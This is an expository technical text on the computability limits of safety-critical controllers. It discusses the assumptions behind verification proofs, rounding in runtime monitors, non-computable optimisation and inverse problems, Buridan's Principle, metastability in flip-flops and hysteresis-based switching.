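The proof also assumes that every distance reading is within 0.25 of the true value. A stuck sensor can violate this limit within a second or two, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The engineer has to get the limit from sensor tests because the proof cannot confirm it.

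The proof also assumes that the robot receives a new command at least every $T$ seconds and that each command takes effect at the moment of measurement. The calculation causes little delay. At a clock rate of 100 megahertz, the slowest of the four networks takes less than 7 microseconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 0.2 millimetres. A missed command is much more serious. With a one-second period, a robot that is 1 metre from the wall and moving at the permitted speed of 1 metre per second hits the wall if the next command is at all late.

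Several programs also have to work correctly. KeYmaera X relies on the commercial program Mathematica for some of its arithmetic, and the network verifier combines several other solvers, so its answers depend on their theoretical soundness. Teuber and colleagues wrote their own steps to unroll a network's loops for Daisy and restore them afterwards. A compiler from the chip manufacturer Xilinx then turns the result into a circuit. The clock-cycle counts come from this compiler, not from measurements on a chip. The chip also has to work as designed, because a single flipped bit can change a number by far more than any rounding error.

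If a network is too large to verify, an engineer can put a monitor around it. The monitor checks each command against a proved safety envelope and substitutes a safe command for any that falls outside it. VeriPhy, which Teuber and colleagues discuss as an alternative, builds such a monitor from the envelope and a fallback controller. The guarantee then covers the whole system, but not the network's own decisions.

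The monitor has to do arithmetic too, and its rounding can let a dangerous command through. Suppose $T$ is 0.1 seconds and the monitor stores it with four fractional bits, chopping off the rest, which gives 0.0625. When the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the monitor will accept speeds up to 16 metres per second, although the true limit is 10. At 16, the robot would end up 0.6 metres inside the wall. Rounding $T$ up to 0.125 instead gives a limit of 8, which is safe but lower than necessary.

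Careful rounding in the monitor can't make up for an envelope that leaves no room for error. At the wall, even a monitor with exact arithmetic would approve a command of 0 for the robot that can't reverse, and a small error in the motor would still cause a collision.

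## Which continuous problems can no digital computer solve?

Mathematicians have proved that some continuous problems are unsolvable on a digital computer, however much precision, time or memory it has. Storing the monitor's period with more bits, by contrast, would bring its speed limit closer to the true one.

### Numbers and functions that a program can approximate

The proofs use a mathematical model of a digital computer called a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, which serves as its memory. It has unlimited time and never malfunctions. A Turing machine can run any program that a real computer can, so if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no digital computer can either.

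A machine cannot write out a number with infinitely many digits, but it can approximate one. A real number $x$ is computable if some program, given any whole number $k$, produces a fraction within $2^{-k}$ of $x$. All fractions are computable, and so are $\pi$ and $\sqrt{2}$. Most real numbers are not computable, because we can put all programs in a numbered list, but no such list can contain all the real numbers.

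We can define one of these non-computable numbers using the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing's work implies that no program can correctly determine, for every $n$, whether program $n$ stops. Now let

$$H = \sum_{n\,:\,\text{program } n \text{ stops}} 2^{-n}.$$

The $n$th binary digit of $H$ is 1 if program $n$ stops and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could approximate $H$ to any accuracy would therefore solve the halting problem, so $H$ is not computable. A computer can still approach $H$ from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding $2^{-n}$ whenever program $n$ stops. But it can never compute how much is still missing.

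A function $f$ is computable if some program can approximate $f(x)$ to within any given error, using approximations of $x$. The program may request approximations as accurate as it needs, but it must stop after finitely many steps. In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026) let an outside source supply the approximations, so their definition covers every real $x$, including non-computable ones.

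### Why a computable function can't jump

Every function that is computable in this sense is continuous. Suppose a program produces an answer within $2^{-n}$ of $f(x)$. It has requested only finitely many approximations of $x$, and the most accurate request allowed an error of $2^{-k}$. If each approximation was twice as accurate as requested, then it is also a valid approximation of any $x'$ within $2^{-(k+1)}$ of $x$. The program could therefore receive the same numbers for $x'$ and would give the same answer. That answer is within $2^{-n}$ of both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so the two values differ by at most $2 \times 2^{-n}$. Since this works for every $n$, we can bring $f(x')$ as close as we like to $f(x)$ by choosing $x'$ close enough to $x$, which is what continuity means.

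A function that jumps is therefore not computable, and such jumps occur whenever a controller switches actions at a threshold. Some continuous functions are not computable either, such as the function that always equals $H$.

### A best plan that no program can find

Suppose a spacecraft has two thrusters that push in the same direction. In one second, the first gives a push of 1 and the second gives $1 + d$, where $d$ is a small manufacturing difference. The controller needs a total push of 1, give or take $e$, and wants the shortest total firing time. If it fires them for $x_1$ and $x_2$ seconds, with negative values for firing backwards, the problem is to

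$$\text{minimise } |x_1| + |x_2| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_1 + (1+d)x_2 - 1| \le e.$$

The best plan uses only the stronger thruster and aims for the smallest acceptable push. With $e = 0.1$, it looks like this:

| $d$ | Best plan $(x_1, x_2)$ | Total firing time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| −0.0001 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| 0 | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) or any mixture | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | (0, 0.89991) | 0.89991 |
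| 0.01 | (0, 0.89109) | 0.89109 |

When $d$ passes through zero, the best plan jumps from one thruster to the other, and no program can always find a best plan to within 0.5. Suppose $d$ is exactly zero and every approximation the program receives is 0. The program has to print a plan after finitely many of these. But the same approximations are also valid for some tiny positive $d$ and some tiny negative $d$, so the plan would have to be within 0.5 of both (0.9, 0) and a point very close to (0, 0.9). These are about 1.27 apart. The best compromise, (0.45, 0.45), is about 0.64 from each, so no program can guarantee a smaller error than that. Measuring $d$ more accurately doesn't help, because some nonzero values of $d$ will always be too small to distinguish from zero.

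The minimum firing time is 0.9 divided by the larger of 1 and $1 + d$, so it varies continuously with $d$. An error of 0.001 in $d$ changes it by at most 0.0009, and a program can compute it to any accuracy.

A program can also find a plan that is nearly the best. Suppose the controller is allowed to waste up to 0.001 seconds. It measures $d$ to within 0.00025. If the result is at most 0.0005, it fires the first thruster for 0.9 seconds. That push is always acceptable, and since $d$ can't be more than 0.00075, the plan wastes less than 0.0007 seconds. If the result is higher, the second thruster must be stronger, and the controller fires it for slightly longer than the minimum to allow for the error in $d$. When $d$ is between 0.00025 and 0.00075, the measurement error can decide which thruster fires, but either plan is good enough.

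In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a general theorem of this kind about two sets of problems that come arbitrarily close to each other while their best solutions stay at least $\kappa$ apart. If a computable path leads from one set to the other, and a program can tell which set a problem from either set belongs to, then no program can approximate the best solution with a guaranteed error below $\kappa/2$. For thrusters that differ only slightly, $\kappa$ is about 1.27, so this bound is again about 0.64. Lee and colleagues apply the theorem to problems including investment portfolios, linear programs and neural networks. In several of these, the optimal value is computable but the solution that achieves it is not.

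In model predictive control, a nearly optimal plan is enough when the plan only has to be safe and have a reasonably low objective value. Alsmeier and colleagues also assume limits on how quickly commands can change, and these limits rule out jumps.

### Recovering an image from too few measurements

The thruster problem is a small example of a type of problem that arises in medical imaging. A scanner takes $m$ measurements of an image with $N$ pixels, where $m$ is smaller than $N$, so many images fit the measurements. The measurements are $y = Ax$ plus noise, where $x$ is the image and the matrix $A$ describes the scanner. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is called an inverse problem.

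One way to choose among the possible images is basis pursuit, which picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\text{minimise } \|x\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Ax - y\|_2 \le e.$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is that sum, and $\|Ax - y\|_2$ is the distance between the measurements the image would produce and the real ones. Another method, the square-root lasso, minimises $\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Both methods favour images with few non-zero values. Basis pursuit with $A = (1,\ 1+d)$ and $y = 1$ is the same as the thruster problem.

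In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) asked whether a program could train a neural network to solve every such problem of a given size. They proved that no computable function approximates the basis-pursuit solution with an error below 1/4, or the square-root lasso solution with an error below 1/8, on all measurements of length at most 1 and all matrices up to a certain size. The theorem holds for any $N \ge 2$ and $m < N$, any fixed $e$ between 0 and 1/4, and any fixed fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 5/4. If a problem has several solutions, the theorem holds whichever one the function is meant to approximate.

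The continuity argument is not quite enough to prove this, because Boche and colleagues allow only computable numbers as inputs, and a function can then jump and still be computable. Their example is the function that equals 1 at every computable number and 0 everywhere else. It jumps everywhere, but a program that always prints 1 is correct for every input it can receive. They also use the weakest standard definition of a computable function, due to Banach and Mazur, which requires only that every computable sequence of inputs lead to a computable sequence of outputs. Ruling out functions that meet this definition also rules out those that meet stricter ones.

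The proof therefore uses the halting problem. For the thrusters, let $d_n = 2^{-q}$ if program $n$ stops after $q$ steps, and let $d_n = 0$ if it never stops. No program can determine for every $n$ whether $d_n$ is zero, but $d_n$ is easy to approximate. To find it to within $2^{-k}$, a computer runs program $n$ for $k$ steps. If the program has stopped by then, we know $d_n$ exactly. Otherwise $d_n$ is less than $2^{-k}$, so 0 is close enough.

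Suppose some computable function gave the best plan to within 0.2, and its target at $d = 0$ is (0.9, 0). If program $n$ never stops, the function's output for $d_n$ is the same as for zero. If program $n$ stops, $d_n$ is positive and the best plan uses only the second thruster, so the output is clearly different. We could then compute which programs stop by comparing the two outputs, which is impossible. If the target at zero is (0, 0.9), the same argument works with $-2^{-q}$, and if it is a mixture of the two plans, at least one of the signs produces a large enough jump.

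Boche and colleagues choose the entries of $A$ so that the two competing solutions of basis pursuit are more than 2 apart. They then rule out errors smaller than one eighth of that distance, which gives the 1/4.

They also show that a limit of 1/10 remains even when every problem in the set is well-conditioned, which normally means that a small change in the input has only a small effect on the solution. The problems can be well-conditioned despite the jump because their condition number measures the gap between the closest solutions of two neighbouring problems. When $d = 0$, both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are solutions, so one of them is always close to the best plan for a tiny $d$. The condition number therefore stays small, but a program that must output a single plan still has to handle the jump.

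The theorem also affects programs that improve a solution step by step. Suppose a program starts at (0.45, 0.45) and moves firing time to the stronger thruster at a rate proportional to the saving, say $|d|$ seconds per step. With $d = 0.001$ it takes about 450 steps to reach the best plan, and with $d = 0.000001$ about 450,000. With $d = 0$ it never moves, and its starting point is already a best plan. A plan that has almost stopped changing could therefore be correct or about 0.64 away from the correct one. Boche and colleagues prove that for basis pursuit and the lasso, no program can choose a starting point and a stopping time that guarantee every requested accuracy, so engineers have to rely on stopping rules that usually work.

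The theorem's relevance to real scanners is less clear. The theorem excludes a program that accepts every matrix of a given size, but a program for one particular scanner might still exist. It also covers only two ways of choosing an image. Boche and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a completely different approach would avoid the limit, though they can't rule it out.

A more basic objection is that a doctor wants the true image, and the exact minimiser only estimates it. In the hard cases, two very different images fit the measurements and have almost the same sum of absolute values, so the measurements give little reason to prefer either. If all nearly best images for a given scanner lie close together, a program can approximate the best one by finding any of them.

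### Networks that exist but that no program can train

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen had already proved a related result. For every whole number $K$ above 2, they construct sets of inverse problems for which accurate and stable neural networks exist, but no training algorithm can be relied on to find a network with $K$ correct digits. The best an algorithm can achieve is $K - 1$, even if it makes random choices. The limit also holds on a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly, if the machine receives only approximations of its inputs. Boche and colleagues extend the result to the Banach–Mazur definition.

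In the thruster problem, a correct network exists for every value of $d$, but no general procedure can pick the right network for every $d$ using only approximations of $d$. For any fixed $d$, one trivial network always outputs $(0.9, 0)$, another always outputs $(0,\ 0.9/(1+d))$, and at least one of them is correct. Both are easy to write down, and someone who knows the sign of $d$ can pick the right one.

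A computer can still run a network that has already been trained. Boche and colleagues point out that training on a digital computer produces computable weights. The network then only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function such as $\max(0, x)$, so a program can compute its output to any requested accuracy. The limit is on finding the right weights, and it applies to any kind of model, because the proof shows that the solution itself is not computable.

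These theorems don't weaken the safety proofs in the earlier sections, which all start from given weights. The 5-second guarantee for the cruise controller holds no matter how its designers obtained the weights, even if a better network exists.

### Waves that depend on a slope

Some equations in physics also have non-computable solutions. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved this for the three-dimensional wave equation. According to Fono and colleagues' summary, a wave that starts from computable conditions can still take non-computable values at some rational inputs.

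The reason is that the wave's later height depends on the slope of its starting shape, and a computable function can have a non-computable slope. To construct one, let $q_n$ be the number of steps after which program $n$ stops, and let

$$f(x) = \sum_{n\,:\,\text{program } n \text{ stops}} 2^{-n}\,\frac{\sin\!\left(2^{q_n}(x-1)\right)}{2^{q_n}}.$$

Each program that stops adds a ripple to $f$, and the later it stops, the finer and lower its ripple. To approximate $f$, a computer runs the first $k$ programs for $k$ steps each and includes only the ripples found. The missing ripples from programs after the $k$th add up to at most $2^{-k}$, and so do those from programs that need more than $k$ steps, so $f$ is computable. But at $x = 1$ the $n$th program's ripple has slope $2^{-n}$, however low the ripple is, and the slopes add up to $f'(1) = H$.

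Now let a wave start at rest, with height $f(r)$ at distance $r$ from a central point, and let it travel at speed 1. (The shape needs smoothing near the centre, but this doesn't affect the result.) Waves from all directions meet at the centre, and the height there at time $t$ is

$$f(t) + t\,f'(t).$$

At $t = 1$ the first term is zero and the second is $H$. The height at the centre after one time unit is therefore not computable, even though the starting shape is.

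Whether this is a physical limit depends on the norm, the measure of how close two shapes are. The construction uses a norm in which two shapes are close if their heights are close everywhere. But shapes whose heights agree to within a billionth can still have very different slopes, and a wave's energy depends on its slopes. If we instead measure closeness by the energy of the difference between two waves, an approximation that starts close stays just as close, because the wave equation conserves energy. The whole wave is computable in this norm, although its height at a single point may not be.

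A limit on the curvature of the starting shape also removes the problem. If $f''$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\frac{f(1+h) - f(1)}{h}$$

is within $Mh/2$ of $f'(1)$, so a program can find the slope to any accuracy by choosing a small enough $h$ and computing the heights accurately enough. The function above has no such limit, because its ripples get finer without end. No real material can carry ripples finer than the spacing of its atoms, so the example belongs to the equation more than to any physical wave.

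A cruise controller runs into the same difficulty when it estimates its closing speed from distance readings taken too close together.

### Mechanisms with constraints

Engineers often describe circuits and mechanisms with differential-algebraic equations, which combine rates of change with constraints that must hold at every moment. The linear kind has the form

$$E x'(t) = A x(t) + u(t),$$

where $E$ and $A$ are constant matrices and $u$ is the input. If $E$ has an inverse, this is an ordinary differential equation, and a computable input and starting state give a computable solution. Boche, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions*, study the singular case, in which $E$ has no inverse.

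For example, suppose a machine part has to follow a prescribed path $p(t)$. Let $x_2$ be its position and $x_1$ its velocity, so that

$$x_2' = x_1, \qquad x_2 = p(t).$$

The only solution is $x_2 = p(t)$ and $x_1 = p'(t)$. If the path is the function $f$ from the wave example, the velocity required at time 1 is $H$, which is not computable even though the path is. Boche and colleagues find smoother inputs with the same effect, including some for which every derivative the solution needs is computable except the highest.

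The paper's title makes the result sound more general than it is. Each of these equations has an index, and the solution can contain derivatives of the input of order up to one less than the index. The machine part has index 2, so its solution contains a first derivative. If the index is 1, the constrained part of the solution contains no derivatives, and a computable input gives a computable solution even though $E$ has no inverse. Non-computable solutions therefore begin at index 2, whereas the paper's own example, a series circuit of an inductor, a resistor and a capacitor, has index 1.

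For a controller, this is mostly a reason not to differentiate a signal whose curvature has no known limit. A designer who specifies a smooth path by a formula can calculate the velocity from that formula.

### The temperature of a disk

The choice of norm matters again in the Dirichlet problem, which is to find the steady temperature throughout a region from the temperature along its edge. Boche, Pohl and Poor (2026) study this problem on a disk in *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem*. One way to solve it is with the Poisson integral, a formula that averages the edge temperatures with suitable weights. Another is to find the temperature distribution with the lowest energy among all those that match the edge temperatures.

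The edge temperature is a sum of waves $a_n\cos n\theta + b_n\sin n\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle around the disk, and the lowest energy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\left(a_n^2 + b_n^2\right).$$

Because of the factor $n$, fine waves can add a lot of energy even when they are small. Adding a wave with $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a height of 0.01 degrees to the edge temperature raises the energy by 50.

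Boche and colleagues combine such waves into an edge temperature that a program can approximate to any accuracy, but whose lowest energy is not computable. They can make this minimum equal to any positive number that a program can approach from below, such as $H$. Most methods that search for the minimum approach it from above, but no program can produce a decreasing sequence of energies that converges to a non-computable number of this kind.

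Conversely, they prove that the temperature at a particular point on the edge may be non-computable even if a program can approximate the edge temperature in the energy norm. They conclude that the choice between the two methods should depend on which kind of approximation is available.

In both cases, though, the temperature inside the disk is computable. In the first case, an error of 0.01 degrees along the edge causes an error of at most 0.01 degrees anywhere inside. In the second, the heights of the waves are computable, and in a disk of radius 1, the $n$th wave's height at distance $r$ from the centre is $r^n$ times its height at the edge. At $r = 0.9$, the 200th wave has less than a billionth of its height at the edge, so a program can ignore all but the first few hundred waves.

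### Computable but too slow

Ordinary linear differential equations with constant coefficients, which are common in control engineering, always have a computable solution when the input is computable, but computing it may take far too long. Fono and colleagues measure the time by the number of steps a program needs to get within $2^{-n}$ of the answer. They count a problem as easy if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

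Almost all of these equations provably have smooth inputs that are easy to compute but solutions that are hard to compute, assuming that certain counting problems are hard. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The only exceptions are equations whose solution is just a combination of the input and its derivatives. In $y' + y = u' + u$, for example, the solution is $y = u$ if both start at the same value.

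The difficulty comes from integration, since solving even the simplest equation, $y' = u$, requires finding the area under the curve $u$. Suppose we want to count how many of the $2^n$ settings of $n$ switches turn on a lamp. We can divide an interval into $2^n$ pieces, one for each setting, and draw the same small bump in every piece whose setting turns on the lamp. A computer can find the height of this curve at any point by checking one setting. But computing the total area amounts to counting the settings that work, and no known method can do that quickly for every possible circuit. With 50 switches, there are about a million billion pieces. Friedman proved that there is a single smooth function that is easy to compute but whose integral is as hard to compute as any counting problem of this type.

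The result also covers the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model of a nerve cell with two linear equations for voltage and current. Nonlinear differential equations can be even harder. Their solutions are computable if the rate of change is itself computable and satisfies a Lipschitz condition, but in the worst case, computing them is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

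More time or a faster computer can eventually solve a problem of this kind, but neither can reveal $H$. Time limits complete verifiers for neural networks in the same way.

Fono and colleagues give several reasons why the practical effect may be small. The theorem concerns the worst input, and the proof doesn't identify one that an engineer could watch for. The slowdown may also appear only at very high accuracy. In the lamp example, the bumps must be extremely low to keep the curve smooth, so the count affects only digits far beyond the first few. A controller that sends its commands through a 12-bit converter rarely needs those digits.

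The required accuracy also affects how much work everyday methods take. Halving the time step in explicit Euler roughly halves the error, so each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles the number of steps. Twelve binary digits take a few thousand steps, and 50 take about 10^15.

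## Can a controller always choose between two actions in time?

Suppose a controller brakes whenever the distance $x$ to the car in front is less than 52 metres, and otherwise keeps its speed. No program can follow this rule correctly for every real distance, because the rule is discontinuous at 52 and computable functions on the real numbers are continuous. When $x$ is exactly 52, the controller should keep its speed, but a program that has read only finitely many approximations of $x$ can't rule out a slightly shorter distance, at which it should brake.

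At any other distance, a program can find the answer by requesting better approximations. If $x$ is 51.999, an approximation with an error below half a millimetre is enough. The closer $x$ is to 52, the more digits the program needs, with no upper limit.

### Classes that touch

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a finite number of classes. The braking rule is a classifier with two classes, and VerticalCAS is a classifier with nine, one for each advisory.

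A class is semi-decidable if some program eventually answers "yes" for every input in it, though the program may run forever on other inputs. Boche and colleagues prove that a classifier is computable exactly when all its classes are semi-decidable. A computer can then run the programs for all the classes side by side and wait for one to answer. For the braking rule, a program can confirm that a distance is below 52 whenever it is, but if the distance is exactly 52, no program can confirm that it is 52 or more.

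Therefore, no classifier with two or more classes is computable on an unbroken range of inputs, such as all distances from 0 to 200 metres. A gap between the classes removes the problem. If one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other those between 2 and 3, a program only has to check whether the input is above 1.5.

A classifier is not computable if two of its classes meet at a point that is a possible input. Boche and colleagues also state that a classifier is never computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together, which is too strong if taken literally. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 come arbitrarily close to those between 1 and 2, but if 1 can't occur as an input, both classes are semi-decidable, so the classifier is computable by their own earlier result. This exception is of little use to a controller, because the program may still need any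 number of digits of the input and so can't guarantee an answer by a deadline.

Boche and colleagues prove that no program can give a warning exactly when its answer is wrong, because the correctly and incorrectly answered inputs would again be two classes that touch. Adding a class for "none of the above" fails for the same reason. They conclude that in some situations, an automated system can't recognise all its own failures and ask a person for help.

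A cautious warning is still possible. Suppose a program measures the distance to within 1 centimetre and warns whenever the reading is within 2 centimetres of 52 metres. Every answer without a warning is then correct. Some warnings are unnecessary, and between 1 and 3 centimetres from the threshold, the measurement error can determine whether a warning appears. The theorem doesn't exclude this kind of warning, because it concerns warnings that depend only on the true distance.

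### What quantisation restores

None of these limits apply when a controller has finitely many possible inputs. The 12-bit converter for distances up to 200 metres has 4,096 outputs, and a program can store the right action for each one in a table. Similarly, Boche and colleagues show that every classifier on a bounded set of whole numbers is computable.

The table is exact for the converter's outputs but not for the actual distances. The two outputs nearest to 52 metres represent 51.966 and 52.015 metres, and the converter switches between them at 51.990. At 51.995 metres, the controller therefore keeps its speed when the original rule requires braking. Boche and colleagues prove that if a function isn't computable, no program can determine for every real input whether rounding the input has changed the function's value significantly. An engineer rarely needs to determine this, because it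 is enough to know that the threshold has moved by about a centimetre, which a safety margin can cover.

However, the converter is a physical device, and it still has to produce one output or the other before the computer reads the result, even if the voltage is halfway between the two.

### Buridan's Principle

Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no mechanism, digital or analog, can be certain to choose between two actions by a deadline. The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one.

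Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let $A_t(x)$ be the ass's position at time $t$ if it starts at $x$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. Lamport's main assumption is that the ass's position at any fixed time depends continuously on where it started. A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so for some $x$,

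$$0 < A_t(x) < 1.$$

From that starting point, the ass has not reached either bale by time $t$. By continuity, the same is true of a small range of starting points around it. The argument holds for every $t$, including one long enough for the ass to starve, and it does not depend on how the ass decides.

Lamport applies the argument to a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. When the train comes, the car is on the far side of the track if the driver arrived long before the train, and still on the near side if the driver arrives after it. If the car's position at that moment depends continuously on the driver's arrival time, some arrival times leave the car on the track.

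A driver who has to pass a tree on the left or the right is better off, because the car can slow down more the more directly it is heading for the tree. The car may then stand in front of the tree for a very long time, but it never hits the tree. Lamport also considers a plane, which can't stop, flying past a balloon and able to turn in any direction. If planes that start far enough to one side, above or below always pass the balloon on that side, then some starting positions in between lead to a collision.

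Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, turned this into a calculation. An arbiter is a device that determines which of two buttons someone pressed first. If the presses are almost simultaneous, either answer will do, but the arbiter must give one by its deadline. Branicky describes the device by differential equations with Lipschitz constant $L$, so two slightly different states can move apart by at most a factor of $e^{LT}$ in time $T$. Suppose the timing of the presses differs by $\delta$ between two runs that end with opposite answers. The states differ at first by an amount proportional to $\delta$ and must end a fixed distance apart, which takes at least

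$$T \ge \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

where $K$ depends on the device. If the arbiter always met its deadline, there would be such pairs of runs for every $\delta$, however small, so no fixed deadline is long enough.

The time needed to decide grows slowly as the gap between presses shrinks. Branicky designed an idealised arbiter that takes about 6.9 seconds for presses a thousandth of a second apart and 13.8 seconds for presses a millionth of a second apart, with $L = 1$ per second.

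### Testing the premises

Noise does not guarantee that a controller will decide in time. Tiny vibrations prevent anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but Lamport argues that a random vibration is as likely to keep a ball from falling as to make it fall. Likewise, noise prevents anyone from starving the ass deliberately, but the ass can still starve by accident.

The suggestion to take a default action whenever the mechanism can't decide also fails, because the mechanism then has to decide whether it can decide, which is the same problem. Branicky proves that adding a third output, such as "I don't know", doesn't help either.

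A third objection is that an electronic switch always ends up at 0 or 1, so its behaviour must be discontinuous. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, which dates from 1976, Lamport and Palais (2017) answer that only the final state depends discontinuously on the starting state. The state at any fixed time varies continuously with the starting state, and a switch that starts near the balance point takes longer to settle.

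The continuity premise is well supported for devices that obey ordinary differential equations, but Lamport and Palais know of no general theorem for partial differential equations. Quantum measurements with discrete outcomes are another possible exception. Lamport analyses one such device and finds that it can fail to register either outcome, but says he has no general argument.

The principle also requires a continuous range of inputs, and most steps in a computer don't have one. A stored bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer reads it only when it isn't changing, so comparing two numbers already in memory takes a fixed time. The difficulty arises where signals enter the computer from outside, such as at the converter.

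No experiment can show that a decision takes unbounded time, because an arbiter that is undecided after a week might still decide within a year. Lamport draws the weaker practical conclusion that a decision may occasionally take much longer than usual. He reports that a test circuit can find inputs that make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

### Metastability in circuits

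Engineers knew about this limit in the 1950s, forgot it and rediscovered it in the early 1970s, according to Lamport's note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*. They call the undecided state metastability and can calculate how often it causes a failure.

Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, explains how it happens in a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The bit depends on which of two points in the circuit has the higher voltage. At each tick of the clock, the flip-flop copies its input. If the input is changing at that moment, the two voltages can end up almost equal. Their difference then grows exponentially from its starting value $V_0$,

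$$V(t) = V_0\,e^{t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the circuit's time constant. The flip-flop has decided when the difference reaches some value $V_1$, which takes $\tau \ln(V_1/V_0)$.

If $V_0$ is equally likely to have any value up to $V_1$, the probability that the flip-flop is still undecided after a waiting time $S$ is $e^{-S/\tau}$. Noise changes $V_0$, but it is as likely to bring the voltages closer together as to move them apart. The flip-flop can become metastable whenever its input changes within a short window $T_W$ around a clock tick. With $F_C$ ticks and $F_D$ input changes per second, this happens $T_W F_C F_D$ times per second, so the mean time between failures is

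$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{e^{S/\tau}}{T_W F_C F_D}.$$

For example, let $\tau$ and $T_W$ both be 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), with a 100 MHz clock and an input that changes 10 million times per second. The flip-flop then becomes metastable 50,000 times per second. How often this causes a failure depends on how long the next part of the circuit waits before it reads the bit:

| Waiting time (nanoseconds) | Mean time between failures |
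|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 seconds |
| 1 | 2.7 hours |
| 1.5 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | about 150,000 years |

This clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, which leaves plenty of time for the bit to settle. The usual circuit, a two-flip-flop synchroniser, passes the bit to a second flip-flop one tick later. The signal then reaches the computer after an unpredictable delay of one or two ticks, but its value is almost certain to be a definite 0 or 1.

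A wait of 2 nanoseconds is negligible for a cruise controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. Faster or hotter circuits need more care. Ginosar gives the example of a synchroniser on a chip at low voltage and high temperature, with $\tau = 100$ picoseconds, $T_W = 200$ picoseconds, a 1 GHz clock and 1,000 input changes per second. By the formula, the synchroniser would fail about every two minutes with one tick of waiting, every month with two and every 1,700 years with three. A chip with 1,000 such synchronisers would fail about 1,000 times as often.

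Duplicating the synchroniser can make matters worse, because one copy may settle on 0 and the other on 1. Ginosar describes a spacecraft in which such a disagreement switched on too many units at once during testing and destroyed the power supply. Researchers disagree about whether a redundant design can reduce failures. *Noise modeling effects in redundant synchronizers* (El-Amawy, Naraghi-Pour and Hegde, 1993) concludes that it can, using the same model of circuit noise from which Kleeman had concluded the opposite.

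Such low failure rates are also hard to confirm by simulation. The book chapter *Metastability Measurements* points out that a failure probability of $10^{-15}$ corresponds to a starting voltage difference of about $10^{-15}$ of the supply voltage. Double-precision numbers just above 1 are about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ apart, so a simulator's rounding errors can be as large as the difference it must track.

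### Overlapping regions and hysteresis

A circuit that waits long enough delivers a definite number, but the controller still needs a rule that tolerates errors in that number. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (2018) starts from the fact that if a program must always answer, and its answer may depend only on the input, it gives the same answer for every input in an unbroken range. The paper then drops one of these requirements, so that the program either sometimes gives no answer or may give different answers for the same input.

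It is usually better for a controller if the conditions for its two actions overlap. Suppose braking is acceptable at any distance below 54 metres and keeping the speed is acceptable at any distance above 52. The controller measures the distance to within 0.5 metres and brakes if the reading is below 53. When it brakes, the true distance is below 53.5, and when it doesn't, the true distance is at least 52.5. Measurement error can therefore change the choice only where both actions are acceptable, so one measurement is enough. However, the controller is not fully predictable, because at a true distance of 53 metres it may brake on one occasion and not on another.

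Buridan's Principle still applies when the acceptable answers overlap. Branicky's arbiter may give either answer when the presses are close together, but it can still miss its deadline. The overlap makes the choice computable, and the circuit's waiting time makes a physical failure unlikely.

Near 53 metres, noise could also make this controller switch between braking and not braking at every sample. Hysteresis prevents this by using two thresholds and storing the current action. For example, the controller could start braking when the reading falls below 52.5 metres and stop only when it rises above 53.5. With errors of up to 0.5 metres, no single distance can produce readings beyond both thresholds, so noise alone can't cause repeated switching. However, the controller reacts later than it would with a single threshold at 53. Its action also depends on past readings, so a safety proof has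 to include the current action in the state.

Repeated switching is more dangerous when the two actions lead in opposite directions. Suppose a robot is heading for a post and steers towards whichever side of the post it appears to be on. At each sample it moves 1 centimetre sideways, but its position measurement can be wrong by 2 centimetres. When it is 1 centimetre to the right of centre, it may appear to be on the left and steer back. If this happens often enough, the robot will hit the post.

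*Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) reports that PPO and DQN, two common reinforcement-learning methods, can produce controllers with this weakness. It divides the states into two sets that overlap around the critical points, and enlarges both by tracing the system's motion backwards. It then trains a separate controller for each set and uses hysteresis to switch between them. The combined controller withstands measurement noise up to a chosen size, but the designer must first find the critical points and then train two more controllers.

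### Defaults, tolerances and blends

A controller can also have a default action. For example, it can brake at the end of each period unless a program has confirmed that keeping the speed is safe. If the program is still running at the deadline, the controller brakes, so the program never has to recognise the difficult cases. Lamport's objection to defaults still applies to the circuit that checks whether the confirmation has arrived, so that circuit needs a synchroniser and a few extra nanoseconds. The controller will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the method works only if the default action is safe in every state where the deadline may pass. Braking is often safe for a car, but an aircraft may have no safe default action.

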